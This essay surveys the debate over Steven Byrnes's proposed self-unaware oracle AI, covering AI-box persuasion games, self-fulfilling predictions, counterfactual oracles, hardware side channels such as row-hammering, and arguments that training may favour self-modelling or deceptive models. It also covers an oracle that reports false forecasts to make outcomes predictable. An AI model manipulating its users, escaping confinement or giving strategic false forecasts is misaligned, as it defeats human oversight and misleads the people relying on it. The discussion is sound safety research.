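# Can an AI that answers questions be built without knowledge of itself?

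## The proposal, and the premise it depends on

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. In July 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed a "self-unaware" oracle on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. The oracle's model of the world could cover physics, medicine and human behaviour in great detail, but the system would not recognise anything in that model as itself. Byrnes argued that it would not manipulate people or try to protect itself, because it would not know that it existed. A commenter replied that such a system would probably be safe, but that nobody knows how to build one.

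### Oracles and the harm that answers can do

Interest in oracles grew out of a worry about the power of intelligent machines. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a machine much more intelligent than people will be much better than they are at achieving its goals, and its makers may have given it the wrong ones. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses one possible precaution, which is to build an oracle, a machine that can answer questions but is prevented from doing anything else. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts the oracle with the "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on goals of its own.

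Some of the benefit is physical. A machine with no limbs and no factory has fewer ways to escape, and a thick wall holds even against a machine that could outwit a clever lock. The companion paper also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists and Kantians each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would differ wildly. If the same groups were asked for a safe oracle, they would all describe an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. That specification is far shorter than a full account of what any one group wants, so it ought to be easier to meet. The argument shows that the specification is simple but leaves open whether anyone can meet it, and Byrnes's design has the same gap.

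Answers have effects too, because people act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran a series of games in which he played a confined AI and other people played its gatekeeper, with ten dollars for any gatekeeper who kept him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of the five games. Five role-playing games are weak evidence, but a superhuman persuader would presumably do better. The companion paper also mentions less conspicuous risks: the oracle might provide a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or the economy might depend on it so heavily that no one dares to switch it off. Restricting the output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows manipulation but doesn't prevent it, since the content of the answers can still push people in a chosen direction.

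All of that assumes an oracle that tries to influence its users, but a different problem arises even if the system aims only to be accurate. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) raises the safety concern that a question-answering system's answer may be a self-fulfilling prediction, one that becomes true, or more likely, because somebody made it. Suppose a bank has nervous depositors (the figures here are invented). If the oracle publishes a 2 per cent chance of collapse, the depositors stay calm and the chance really is 2 per cent. If it publishes 95 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 95 per cent. Each figure is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) writes the condition as P(B | A, answer = p) = p, where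 B is the event, A is whatever the questioner takes as given and p is the probability that the oracle reports. The equation usually has several solutions, and accuracy does not determine which one the oracle reports, so whatever does determine it also affects whether the bank collapses.

One remedy is Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle". As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* describes it, the system switches at random between two modes. In read mode, people see the answer and the system's reward is always zero. In reward mode, nobody sees the answer and the system receives 1 or −1 depending on whether it was right. The system would still gain from influencing the world in reward mode, but it has no channel for doing so. This safeguard leaves the system's knowledge unchanged. Another approach, programming explicit rules into an oracle, would require more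 self-knowledge. The companion paper notes that the oracle would first have to understand its own existence, its physical location and the consequences of its actions. Byrnes instead wanted to remove that understanding.

### Learning by prediction

His design assumes that the system is trained by self-supervised learning, which hides part of the data and trains the system to guess it from the rest. To predict well, the system has to contain some representation of how the world is and what will happen in it, which researchers call a world-model. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a follow-up post of August 2019 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities), Byrnes gave the example of a film of a falling rock. To predict the picture a few seconds later, the system must predict that the rock will stop at the ground.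 Similarly, if a character says he is going to sit down, he is more likely to head for a chair than to start dancing. Nobody needs to label any examples, since the data already contain the right answers, and a system that makes enough of these guesses has to learn a great deal about how objects and people behave.

Gradient descent is the usual way to improve the system. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. After each poor guess, gradient descent nudges the settings in whatever direction would have made the right answer more probable. Engineers understand this short procedure well, but not the network it produces. When a commenter pressed Byrnes about GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, he himself said that its inner workings remain a mystery.

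Reinforcement learning differs from both because the system acts on its surroundings, which respond, and it receives a score. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores. Byrnes used the traditional reinforcement learner as his standard example of a self-aware system because its models contain a special concept of its own actions. He thought his oracle was incompatible with reinforcement learning and hoped to build it without the technique.

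### A world-model with no "me"

Byrnes labelled *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* preliminary brainstorming, but he claimed in it that self-unaware systems would be safe to operate, that people could plausibly build them by continuing along known paths of AI development, and that they would compete with any other type of AI. He defined a self-unaware system as one whose world-model does not contain the system, any part of it or any of its consequences as "specially-flagged entities". The definition concerns information, and the proposal does not depend on whether machines have experiences.

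The word "specially" matters because a self-unaware system may hold plenty of facts about itself. Byrnes imagined one running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It could learn from news stories that an AI project was using that supercomputer, and it would store this like any other fact about Mexico, without concluding that the project is "me". It lacks a self-model, meaning a representation, inside the world-model, of the system itself, its outputs or their effects, recognised as its own. Someone with total amnesia might read his own biography in a rather similar way, learning every fact in it without realising that it is about him.

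Byrnes argued in the comments that this should make the system safe because a system needs two kinds of knowledge to steer events on purpose. It needs to know what it is doing ("I wrote '0' into register X") and what follows from it (the programmers see the register and change their behaviour). With both, it can learn how its own decisions connect to the rest of the world. Censoring the training data is meant to remove the second kind, and he agreed with a commenter that this would be very hard. He proposed to remove the first kind instead. The world-model could then be full of information about programmers and how they react, but it would have no "my action" at the start of the causal chain.

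He supported the idea by analogy with David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", arguing that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. That may well be right as a point about logic, but gradient descent does not work by deduction. It keeps whatever improves prediction, so if a self-model improved prediction, one could form in the network even if no valid argument led to it.

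Byrnes also misapplied his own definition at first. He wrote that any system that takes an input, performs a deterministic computation and produces an output is self-unaware, because a correct computation gives the same result wherever it runs. A reader pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement learner is a deterministic program too, and Byrnes added a note to the post conceding that his example was wrong by his own definition. Whether a system is self-unaware therefore depends on what its computation represents, which is much harder to determine than the type of computation it performs.

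Byrnes described three forms the system might take. The first was a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine more powerful than any real computer could be, running Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Byrnes used it as the upper limit on what prediction could achieve. The second, more practical form was a future descendant of GPT-2, built on the Transformer (the network design behind GPT-2) or a better successor. The third was a learner loosely modelled on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. It would form small predictive models of short stretches of data, then higher-level models of which small ones occur, in what order, in different contexts. He warned against taking the brain comparison literally, since a real neocortex can learn about itself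 by moving muscles and watching what happens.

He later corrected the Solomonoff case. The hypercomputer selects a predictive program, and the proposal depends on that program being self-unaware, which he now thought was "not so obvious". The same correction seems to apply to the descendant of GPT-2, where the worry is that the network found by gradient descent might have a concept of itself even though gradient descent has none.

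### How to put a question to it

A system with no notion of itself cannot know that it is in a conversation, so it cannot use its intelligence to work out what a questioner wants. Byrnes's solution was to have ordinary, unintelligent code search the world-model. To find a cure for cancer, the code looks through possible futures in which somebody discovers one within ten years and returns the future that the world-model rates as most probable, which he called the "least improbable scenario". The result might describe a university scientist who finds that immune therapy X and blood therapy Y together cure all cancers. The code writes this result to disk and stops, and the world-model contains no record of the search. People then combine X and Y themselves. Byrnes compared the method to giving GPT-2 the opening of a sentence about how scientists finally cured cancer in 2030 and letting the model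 finish it.

Byrnes identified ways this could go wrong. The most likely future without cancer might be one in which a plague has killed everyone, in which case he suggested asking for the next most likely. That scenario might look fine but involve a therapy that also causes a plague, a detail the description happened to omit. To guard against this, he proposed checking that the scenario's probability was not extremely small and asking follow-up questions, such as how the therapy would likely affect lifespan. Answers could still be incomplete, and he trusted only that they would not be manipulative.

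An oracle that is used repeatedly may end up having to predict itself. If it keeps read-only access to the internet after its cancer cure makes the news, its world-model will include a famous oracle in Mexico, which the system will try to predict as it would anything else. The prediction will be imperfect, because a perfect one would require the system to simulate itself simulating itself without end. If someone then requests a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the likeliest scenario may begin with scientists in Mexico consulting their oracle, so the answer will depend on what the system predicts that oracle will recommend. If it wrongly predicts manipulation, it will output manipulation, even though it has no manipulative aim. Byrnes thought such a specific error extremely unlikely, but he advised asking instead how a group with no access to AI oracles might find the cure.

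That wording has a drawback. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects to a similar one, which asks how likely an event is if nobody ever learns the answer. The asker will read the answer, so the premise is false, and where the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. This would make the answer useless for the nervous bank, but it hardly matters for a drug, because a compound that kills tumours in a world without oracles should also kill them in ours.

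### The reply that separates the premise from the conclusion

The commenter who had raised the point about deterministic programs also objected more broadly that training for prediction may well produce self-knowledge, because knowing that you are a thing that affects the world often helps you to predict the world. The commenter thought Solomonoff induction was a peculiar case because it is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses, so it could not include itself among them. In the commenter's view, the other two examples could easily turn out to be self-aware, and the brain-like learner even sounded like a description of humans, who are self-aware.

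Byrnes answered that a self-model need not be a perfect simulation. A system could hold a belief as vague as "I am a predictive world-model, probably running on some hardware somewhere" and start looking for clues about the hardware. He wanted a world-model without even that belief, and suggested that a search through a vast space of predictive models might, with the right set-up, settle on one. The commenter granted that a self-unaware oracle would be safe if somebody could build it, or at least that self-unawareness was reasonably likely to fix the problems that come from agency, but objected: "My claim is that we have no idea how to do this".

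Byrnes's proposal depends on two claims. The safety conditional is the claim that if an oracle is self-unaware, it is safe. The feasibility premise is the claim that people can build a self-unaware oracle, check that it is self-unaware, and keep it that way. The commenter accepted the conditional with a hedge and rejected the premise. Byrnes did not claim to have proved either, and said he was still searching for a more rigorous version of the idea. Other participants in the thread doubted the conditional, pointing out that evolution has no self-knowledge and still produces creatures that fight to survive.

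### Five claims inside one premise

The feasibility premise contains five claims. A self-unaware oracle must be possible in principle, and there must be a known method for building one. Its makers must be able to check that the method worked. The system must remain unaware of itself once people start using it, and it must still be useful enough to be worth the effort. Any of these claims can fail while the others hold, and each failure has different consequences.

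The claim that such an AI is possible is the hardest part of the premise to attack. Byrnes remarked that the space of all computable functions is "a pretty big space to explore", and it would be surprising if none of them combined a rich world-model with no self-model. If every model good enough to find a cancer cure must contain a self-model, no engineering could rescue the design. But, as the commenter argued, the size of the space doesn't help anyone find the right function in it. Without a known method, the premise is false today but might become true later, which makes it a research problem with an uncertain timeline.

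A developer also needs a way to check whether an oracle is self-unaware. Without one, a developer who built such an oracle by luck couldn't tell it from a self-aware one, and would have no good reason to trust it even if it was safe. The commenter saw no way to know in advance whether a given system would be self-unaware. Byrnes hoped that some separation between world-knowledge and self-knowledge inside the program would allow a formal guarantee.

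Even a system that passes on its first day can learn about itself later, or may have had a leak all along. The information could come from newspaper stories about the oracle or from the hardware. Byrnes mentioned race conditions, faults in which a program's behaviour depends on which of two processes finishes first, and which could let information about the physical machine into the world-model. He also gave the deliberately silly example of a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, so that a pattern-finder with access to a clock would learn to exploit the delay. The safety argument holds only as long as the system remains ignorant of itself. Resetting the oracle after each run, which the companion paper to *Thinking Inside the Box* lists among its precautions, would undo what the system picked up in use but would not remove a self-model that was there from the start.

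A pocket calculator is self-unaware, so Byrnes also needs to show that a self-unaware system can be capable enough to be useful. One participant in the thread complained that a system without learning and optimisation would be ordinary software and hardly an AI. Byrnes replied that his oracle would do a great deal of optimisation but would never choose real-world actions for their anticipated effects. If he is wrong about how capable such a system can be, the design would be safe but would not matter, because others will build something more capable.

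If the premise is false, oracles are not necessarily dangerous. The safety conditional applies only to self-unaware oracles, so a system that knows exactly what it is might be safe for some other reason. The counterfactual oracle is an attempt to provide one. Sixteen days after his first post, Byrnes himself wrote that self-unawareness was "entirely unnecessary".

A small calculation shows how the pieces fit. Every number in it is invented. Let q be the chance that the builders achieve self-unawareness, a the chance that the oracle is safe if they do, and b the chance that it is safe if they do not. The total chance of safety is

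q × a + (1 − q) × b.

With q = 0.1, a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, this comes to 0.095 + 0.27 = 0.365. If somebody removed all remaining doubt about the safety conditional, raising a from 0.95 to 1, the total would rise only to 0.37. If engineers instead raised q from 0.1 to 0.5 while a stayed at 0.95, the total would rise to 0.625. Improving a helps only in the one case in ten where the builders succeed, whereas each success raises an oracle's chance of safety from 0.3 to 0.95. On numbers like these, further argument about whether a self-unaware oracle would be safe is almost no use until somebody can build one.

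Neither value of q is unreasonable. Someone who gives possibility, method and persistence a probability of 0.46 each, assuming in each case that the earlier claims hold, gets a q of about 0.1. Someone who gives each 0.8 gets about 0.51. Two people can therefore differ modestly on each claim and still be far apart on the premise.

The formula leaves out testing, which changes what the developer knows about a system but not the system itself. If a test passes every self-unaware oracle and wrongly passes one in ten of the rest, then out of 100 systems built with q = 0.1, it passes 10 that are self-unaware and 9 that are not. If passing is otherwise unrelated to safety, a system that passes has a probability of about 0.64 of being safe, slightly higher than if the developer had raised q to 0.5 and done no testing. The developer has to discard the other 81 systems.

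If a well-designed oracle is usually safe whether or not it knows what it is, b could be as high as 0.9. The total would then be 0.905 with q at 0.1 and 0.925 with q at 0.5, so the disagreement over feasibility would change the total by only two percentage points.

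## The case that it can be built

Byrnes expected a self-unaware oracle to be fairly easy to design, because he thought a system could learn any amount about the world without learning that it was part of that world. He wrote in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* that a system consolidating its knowledge of anthropology does not thereby know that it is doing so, since that fact is not in the world-model it is building.

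One reader objected that an oracle that reads the whole internet will also read the forum thread in which people are planning it, and suspected that there might be "a wake-up somewhere in there". Byrnes answered that the oracle would understand the thread as an observer outside the universe would. It could learn that humans are self-aware and that some of them want to build an AI that isn't. But it could not think "maybe they're talking about me", because its world-model would contain nothing for "me" to refer to.

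Similarly, a street map can show every street correctly and still lack a "you are here" arrow, and adding more streets will never supply one. But a lost walker can usually work out where the arrow belongs by comparing the map with his surroundings. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for a system that has only a description of the world. If the system can also observe its own activity, it can compare that activity with the description, and the argument no longer shows that it will lack knowledge of itself.

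### Predictors that stand outside the world

The theory of ideal reasoning already contains systems that have knowledge of the world but not of themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, introduces them through a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game.

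Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is in Alexei's position. At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. It keeps a probability distribution over all computable environments and chooses actions with high expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because the agent and its environment are made of different stuff and interact only through fixed inputs and outputs.

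AIXI still falls short of what Byrnes wanted, because its calculations reserve a place for its own actions, as a reinforcement learner's do. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on, is a closer precedent because it takes no actions.

Even that precedent is weak. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and its separation from the world depends on its being a more powerful kind of thing than anything in the world. A real oracle would be smaller than the world and made of the same parts, and its data could include facts about itself.

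The predictor that Solomonoff induction selects might also model itself. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. *Embedded Agency* explains that the method's total loss can exceed any given program's by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that program's starting weight. Suppose the best program without a self-model is 10,000 bits long and a program with one is 11,000 bits long. The longer program starts 1,000 bits behind. If its self-model reduces loss by a tenth of a bit per prediction, it catches up after 10,000 predictions and leads from then on. An ideal predictor will therefore adopt a self-model if it improves predictions enough to make up for the extra length.

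This is why Byrnes had to correct his hypercomputer example. A commenter had already refuted his other example, the deterministic computation, and added that the same argument would prove that humans are not deterministic systems, and so seemed to prove too much. Without either example, Byrnes needed a design that would prevent the AI from having a self-model.

### Keeping two kinds of information apart

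He sketched one in the comments, calling it possible but not realistic. The designers write down a vast collection of world-models by varying many parameters that describe what exists, how things relate and what is happening now. None of the models contains anything flagged as "me", "my knowledge" or "my actions".

A separate program, the controller, starts by giving every model the same probability. It runs each model forward one step, reads the next bit of data and shifts probability towards the models that gave that bit a higher probability. By the usual rule for such updates, if one model gave the bit a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.4, the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's doubles. After processing 100,000 years of video and every document ever written, the controller outputs the best model. The learning is deliberately simple, because the controller applies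 a fixed rule, and nothing in the procedure requires the models to introspect.

Another participant in the thread thought the real purpose of the design was to avoid building an agent. In their view, an agent needs available actions, a world-model with a free parameter for those actions, and a criterion for choosing between the predicted results. Without the free parameter, the system cannot compare the results of giving different answers. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" would not make it an agent. The participant thought the plan could work, but that it would take a lot of hard work on the system's inputs and outputs.

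The difficulty is specifying the collection of models, because nobody can write out by hand a set rich enough to include one that accurately describes cancer. The practical alternative is a neural network, whose parameters have no labels. Leaving out a variable called "me" achieves little if some unlabelled combination of variables can represent the same thing.

Byrnes's other idea was to control where information can travel inside the program. Many programming languages give every variable a type, such as "number" or "text", and a type checker rejects programs that mix types in forbidden ways. Byrnes wanted one type for information about the world and another for information about the system's own computation, such as what it is currently processing. Type checking would then prove that nothing of the second type enters the world-model. He thought this would be a strong guarantee of safety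 even if nobody fully understood how the world-modeller worked.

This approach is attractive because the oracle can read anything about AI. The alternative is to remove every clue from the training data, and one commenter had seen a similar effort fail. He had worked for a company that sold advertising insights and had to strip personal details from its data before exporting it. The company met the legal standard but later found that it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people on average. Byrnes described his own plan as a cybersecurity problem instead.

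In cybersecurity, a side channel is an unintended route through which information leaks. A type-checking proof covers the program as written, but not the physical behavior of the hardware it runs on. Byrnes described race conditions, memory timing and some stranger possibilities in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, another post of August 2019. Thinking about a certain type of zebra might cause the memory chips to send out radio signals that eventually change the system's inputs. Or somebody might inspect the system's internal logs, notice a particular series of thoughts and restart the system with different data.

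Byrnes thought that making such loops too hard for a system to find by chance was a tractable problem. A commenter on his first post was less confident, arguing that the boundary between an algorithm and the physical world exists only in people's models. For instance, a learner might stumble on row-hammering, which corrupts one part of a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the part next to it. The commenter wanted separation to be one of several layers of defence.

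An imperfect barrier might still be worth having, but Byrnes had not yet defined it precisely. He wrote in the August post that he really liked self-unawareness as a solution but hadn't found a way to formalise it beyond the vague notion of isolating the world-model from information about how the system creates and processes it. A type checker needs an exact rule for which variables count as self-knowledge, so the proof cannot begin without one.

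### Dualism by default

If predictors lack self-awareness unless somebody adds it, much of this engineering may be unnecessary. John Maxwell made that argument in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (October 2019), a response to Demski's story about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. He described machine learning algorithms as "Cartesian dualists" about themselves, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. If such an algorithm gets data about itself, it looks for patterns as it would in any other data. The Predict-O-Matic's world-model might therefore include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, which seems to make accurate predictions, and treat it like everything else. Maxwell suspected that self-awareness would require special code to find the machine in its own world-model and give it special treatment, which he called an "ego".

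*Predictions & Self-awareness*, the introduction to the series containing Maxwell's post, illustrates this with mirrors. Many animals notice a moving animal in the mirror, but only some realise that they are looking at themselves. According to the introduction, those animals match the reflection to an inborn sense of self, which evolved for self-preservation. An AI without an inborn sense of self would have nothing to match the reflection to.

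In the comments, Maxwell compared the predictor to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but has to learn how brains work by observation, like everyone else. Similarly, a compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. He also thought the human ego looked like an adaptation, because it extends to parts of the body that matter for survival and reproduction but play no part in thinking. People who meditate or take psychedelic drugs sometimes report that their ego has dissolved, which he took as a further sign that thought does not require an ego. This is weak evidence about machines, but it counts against the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent system must have an ego.

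Maxwell also considered what would happen if the Predict-O-Matic had to predict its own next prediction. A naive version would simulate itself endlessly, a problem Byrnes had also noticed, which would make it useless but not necessarily dangerous. A better version might have a monitor that detects the wasted computation and substitutes a coarser model, perhaps based on the machine's record of past predictions. That model would still describe the machine in the third person, as a journalist could.

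Maxwell also did not expect the machine to look for self-fulfilling predictions. He imagined a famous stock analyst who believes that a company is overvalued and will remain so for a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that his column could make investors sell, which would make the forecast wrong. The analyst drops the column and searches for a forecast that will still be correct after people have read it. A simple predictor has no reason to take this extra step. It also cannot use its own forecast as an input, because it hasn't made the forecast yet. Maxwell assumed that the data would stay completely static during a prediction, and he offered no guarantees for a system that could observe itself making the prediction.

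The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models and that an ego might make a model simpler. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the answer depended on the training data. He expected training to favour a non-dualist version if the Predict-O-Matic made predictions about the real world and its trainers scored it on what happened afterwards. If the trainers instead used a predefined set of situations and outcomes, which the predictions could not affect, he agreed with Maxwell that the machine would end up "pretty dualistic". Maxwell said he had the second kind of training in mind, though neither of them had run an experiment.

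### Machine M

An invented example shows how much a dualist predictor can learn about itself without recognising itself. Every morning a machine called M prints "up" or "down", and later that day a share price rises or falls. The predictor is considering two hypotheses. The first is that the price is independent of what M prints, so the two match with probability 0.5. The second is that traders act on the printout, so the price matches it with probability 0.9.

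The learner sees ten matches in a row. The first hypothesis gave that record a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the second gave it 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The ratio between them is

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357.

If the learner thought the hypotheses equally likely at the start, it is now 99.7 per cent sure that M matters. If it started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, it is now 26 per cent sure, and another ten matches would make it more than 99 per cent sure. It could go on to learn who trades on M's printouts, where M is and what software M runs.

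Now suppose the learner is running on M, and M prints whichever direction the learner thinks more likely. The learner knows that M moves the price, and lacks only the fact that it is M. *Embedded Agency* calls this missing piece a "bridging hypothesis", which connects what an agent can know about itself through introspection with a hypothesis about what the universe is like. Demski and Garrabrant question whether minds work this way, remarking that it is not how they imagine babies learning.

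The learner would forecast better if it knew that it is M. Suppose that on the eleventh morning it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that M will print "up". It therefore gives the price a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 chance of rising. But because the learner favours "up", M prints "up", and the real chance is 0.9. The learner could also correct this underconfidence without a self-model, by learning that its forecasts for this share come true more often than it expects.

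The gap becomes much less secure if the learner can see a record of its own guesses, because it would find that its guesses about M's printouts were always correct. If M were a separate machine whose printouts it guessed correctly 70 per cent of the time, ten correct guesses in a row would have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. If M prints whatever the learner guesses, the probability is 1. Ten correct guesses therefore favour the second explanation by about 35 to 1, and the learner would find this evidence by the same method it used to learn that M mattered. The type-checking design is supposed to keep such records out of the world-model, and Maxwell's assumption of static data excludes them while the system is predicting.

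Byrnes worried about this kind of access. In the comments on *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he described a learner that searches for patterns in everything it can reach, perhaps including its own thought processes. It would learn that sneakers are a type of shoe, and might also learn that its thoughts resemble the associative memory of an artificial general intelligence. Gradient descent would not specifically reward that discovery, but a general habit of looking for patterns would naturally lead to it, and he could not see how to prevent it.

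By June 2021 Byrnes doubted that the gap was secure even without a leak. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he asked whether a barrier like Hume's separates processing information about the world from trying to affect whatever lies outside the program, and concluded that the barrier was imperfect. As an example, he said that some people who believe the universe is a computer simulation probably try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, the operators would see a program that had only ever dealt with the world inside the simulation start trying to affect the world outside, without anyone having to tell it where it was.

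Humans may be a misleading case, since they already choose actions for their consequences. Byrnes thought a pure predictor would need a bigger change, because it would have to start treating the effects of its own computation as relevant. He saw nothing in gradient descent that would push it to do so. He admitted that this argument was not rigorous but was "slightly hopeful" that a rigorous one existed.

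Byrnes had never accepted Maxwell's view that self-unawareness should be the default assumption. In an exchange after the Predict-O-Matic post, he told Maxwell that making a system that knowably remained self-unaware, however much its knowledge and capabilities grew, would be a giant leap towards solving AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He said he had only vague, speculative ideas about how a type-checking proof might achieve this.

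## The case that no one knows how to build it

A month after his first post, Byrnes himself gave reasons to doubt that anyone could build his oracle. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* considered three ways to stop a system from connecting its own processing with its knowledge of how people use AI. The first was to keep everything about AI out of the training data, which he thought was impossible. The second was to have an overseer watch the world-model form and delete any such connection as it appeared, but he couldn't see how to do that. The third was self-unawareness, which he still couldn't define precisely. His critics argued that ordinary training might favour self-knowledge, or at least do nothing to prevent it.

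### Self-knowledge improves predictions

The commenter who rejected the feasibility premise argued that self-knowledge often improves predictions, and machine M shows how large the benefit could be. The learner that didn't know it was M forecast 0.66 when the real chance was 0.9, a loss of about 0.23 bits per forecast on the usual logarithmic measure. If every morning were like that one, a self-model that added 1,000 bits to the program would make up for its added length after about 4,400 forecasts, and a search for accurate predictors would favour it even if nobody wanted a self-model.

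This benefit disappears if the system's outputs have no effect on what it predicts. M's printouts can't change last century's share prices, so knowing that it is M doesn't help a learner guess them. But in a footnote to *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes wrote that it also seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. For instance, a system that remembers getting two beliefs from the same website can revise both if the website turns out to be unreliable. He concluded that withholding this information might make it harder to build a good world-modeller.

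However, training won't necessarily find an ability just because it would be useful. In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes doubted that a predictor would start choosing its computations for their effects outside the program. Gradient descent builds up an ability when each small increase in it helps, and he had a hunch that the first small step toward this one wouldn't help. If he is right, a self-model might form without ever leading to manipulation, which would keep the oracle safe even though it had knowledge of itself.

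All this makes the result of a training run hard to predict, which was the commenter's other complaint. Another participant in the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* suggested that a system would be guaranteed to be self-unaware if it had no feedback loops carrying information about itself. Byrnes agreed, and both thought this would be very difficult to arrange.

### One copy or two

Contrary to Maxwell's dualism, Hubinger thought that an ego might make a model simpler by removing duplication. Suppose the data contain so much information about a predictor that it has to model itself. Its parameters then contain two descriptions of how it makes predictions, one in the machinery that makes them and one in the part of the world-model that describes this machinery. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both. Hubinger thought that this sharing was exactly what Maxwell called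 an ego.

Maxwell replied that a system usually trains on data about something else, so there would be no second copy to remove. He thought of training as compressing a dataset that doesn't include the predictor's own code. Hubinger answered that training simplifies the model, not the dataset, and that modern models have no separate, hand-written predictor. In GPT-2, people specify only the Transformer design. Training produces everything the model knows about how to predict, so all of that knowledge adds to the model's length.

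Hubinger was right about neural networks. Maxwell's picture fits Byrnes's unrealistic design better, because a hand-written controller does the learning in that design, and the world-models contain no description of the controller unless the data require one.

Maxwell then granted that a model might find its own predictions unusually easy to predict, but he denied that it would therefore recognise itself as an entity. He argued that a network would do terribly if asked to work out some of its parameters from the others in the same layer, because nobody had trained it for that task. Hubinger replied that a model doesn't need to understand its parameters. It understands its own predictive process, and therefore its output, so its world-model doesn't need to store the same information again.

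Maxwell wondered whether they now agreed. He compared the situation to seeing staplers around an office. A person can apply the same knowledge to every stapler without concluding that they are all one stapler. They would first have to identify each one as an object to conclude that, and a predictor might never identify its own machinery as an object. In the last reply, Hubinger said they still disagreed, because he expected the pressure towards simple models to produce one that wasn't dualist.

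They still disagreed about whether shared machinery amounts to a self-model. It doesn't quite meet Byrnes's definition, because a network could use one routine both to produce its own answers and to predict the famous oracle in Mexico without anything in its world-model marking the oracle as "me". But its predictions of that oracle would be suspiciously accurate, and if it had access to a record of them, it would have the same clue that exposed M.

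Hubinger's argument also depends on how many bits sharing saves. Suppose a separate, detailed copy of the machinery takes 50,000 bits and a link to the existing machinery takes 2,000 (both figures are invented). Sharing then saves 48,000 bits. But if a rough description such as "a machine in Mexico that is usually right" is enough to fit the data, and takes only 500 bits, the link uses 1,500 bits more than the description. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that has to predict its own answers in detail.

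In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Hubinger expected training to produce deceptive models mainly because they are simpler, even if nothing in training specifically selects for deception. Byrnes found this plausible for a robot that learns to manufacture widgets by reinforcement learning. The robot has to plan ahead, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so the simplest successful model may combine those abilities with some very simple goal. For a predictor, which has no such job, Byrnes thought that a model unable to plan real-world actions would be simpler than one that could, and would predict equally well.

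He also anticipated the objection that planning might come automatically with abilities a predictor needs anyway, such as building predictive models and searching over strategies. Hubinger replied that this was basically his view. Byrnes leaned toward the opposite view but wasn't very certain, and neither estimated how long the competing models would be.

### When predictions change the training data

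Finnveden's argument applies when trainers score a system on events that its predictions have affected. If a model can reason correctly about its own behaviour and find fixed points, its predictions come true, so training keeps that model. The argument doesn't depend on simplicity. Maxwell objected that gradient descent doesn't simulate the future to discover this kind of feedback. Finnveden answered that it doesn't have to, because the feedback is part of the training.

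Developers might create this situation by accident. Finnveden imagined people who think they are training an ordinary predictor and don't realise that it can change the data they use to score it. A question might then have any number of correct answers, and the system's output would be more like an action than a prediction. Byrnes had already described an innocent-looking case in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. Users ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whichever material it named, so its answers determine its later training data.

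The strength of the pressure depends on the training method, as Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson (2023) show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. An invented example illustrates their result. Without a forecast, a shop has a 0.2 chance of closing this year. If an oracle publishes a probability p that it will close, some customers stay away, which adds p/2 to the chance. The real chance is then

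f(p) = 0.2 + p/2.

The only fixed point is 0.4. Suppose the trainers penalise the oracle by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting closure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected penalty is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.2 + p/10.

This is lowest when p is 0. A system that takes full account of its effect on the score will therefore report a zero chance that the shop closes, although the real chance is then 0.2. It gives this false forecast because doing so makes the shop's future more predictable.

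Under ordinary gradient descent, the forecast settles at 0.4 rather than 0. This training treats each outcome as a fixed fact and moves the forecast towards it, so on average the forecast moves towards f(p). Training lowers a forecast of 0.9, which produces a real chance of 0.65, and raises a forecast of 0.1, which produces a real chance of 0.25. Treutlein and Hudson argue that such training tends to find fixed points without selecting the one with the best score. Policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome, would favour the report of 0, as would a search over many learning algorithms that kept the one with the best total score.

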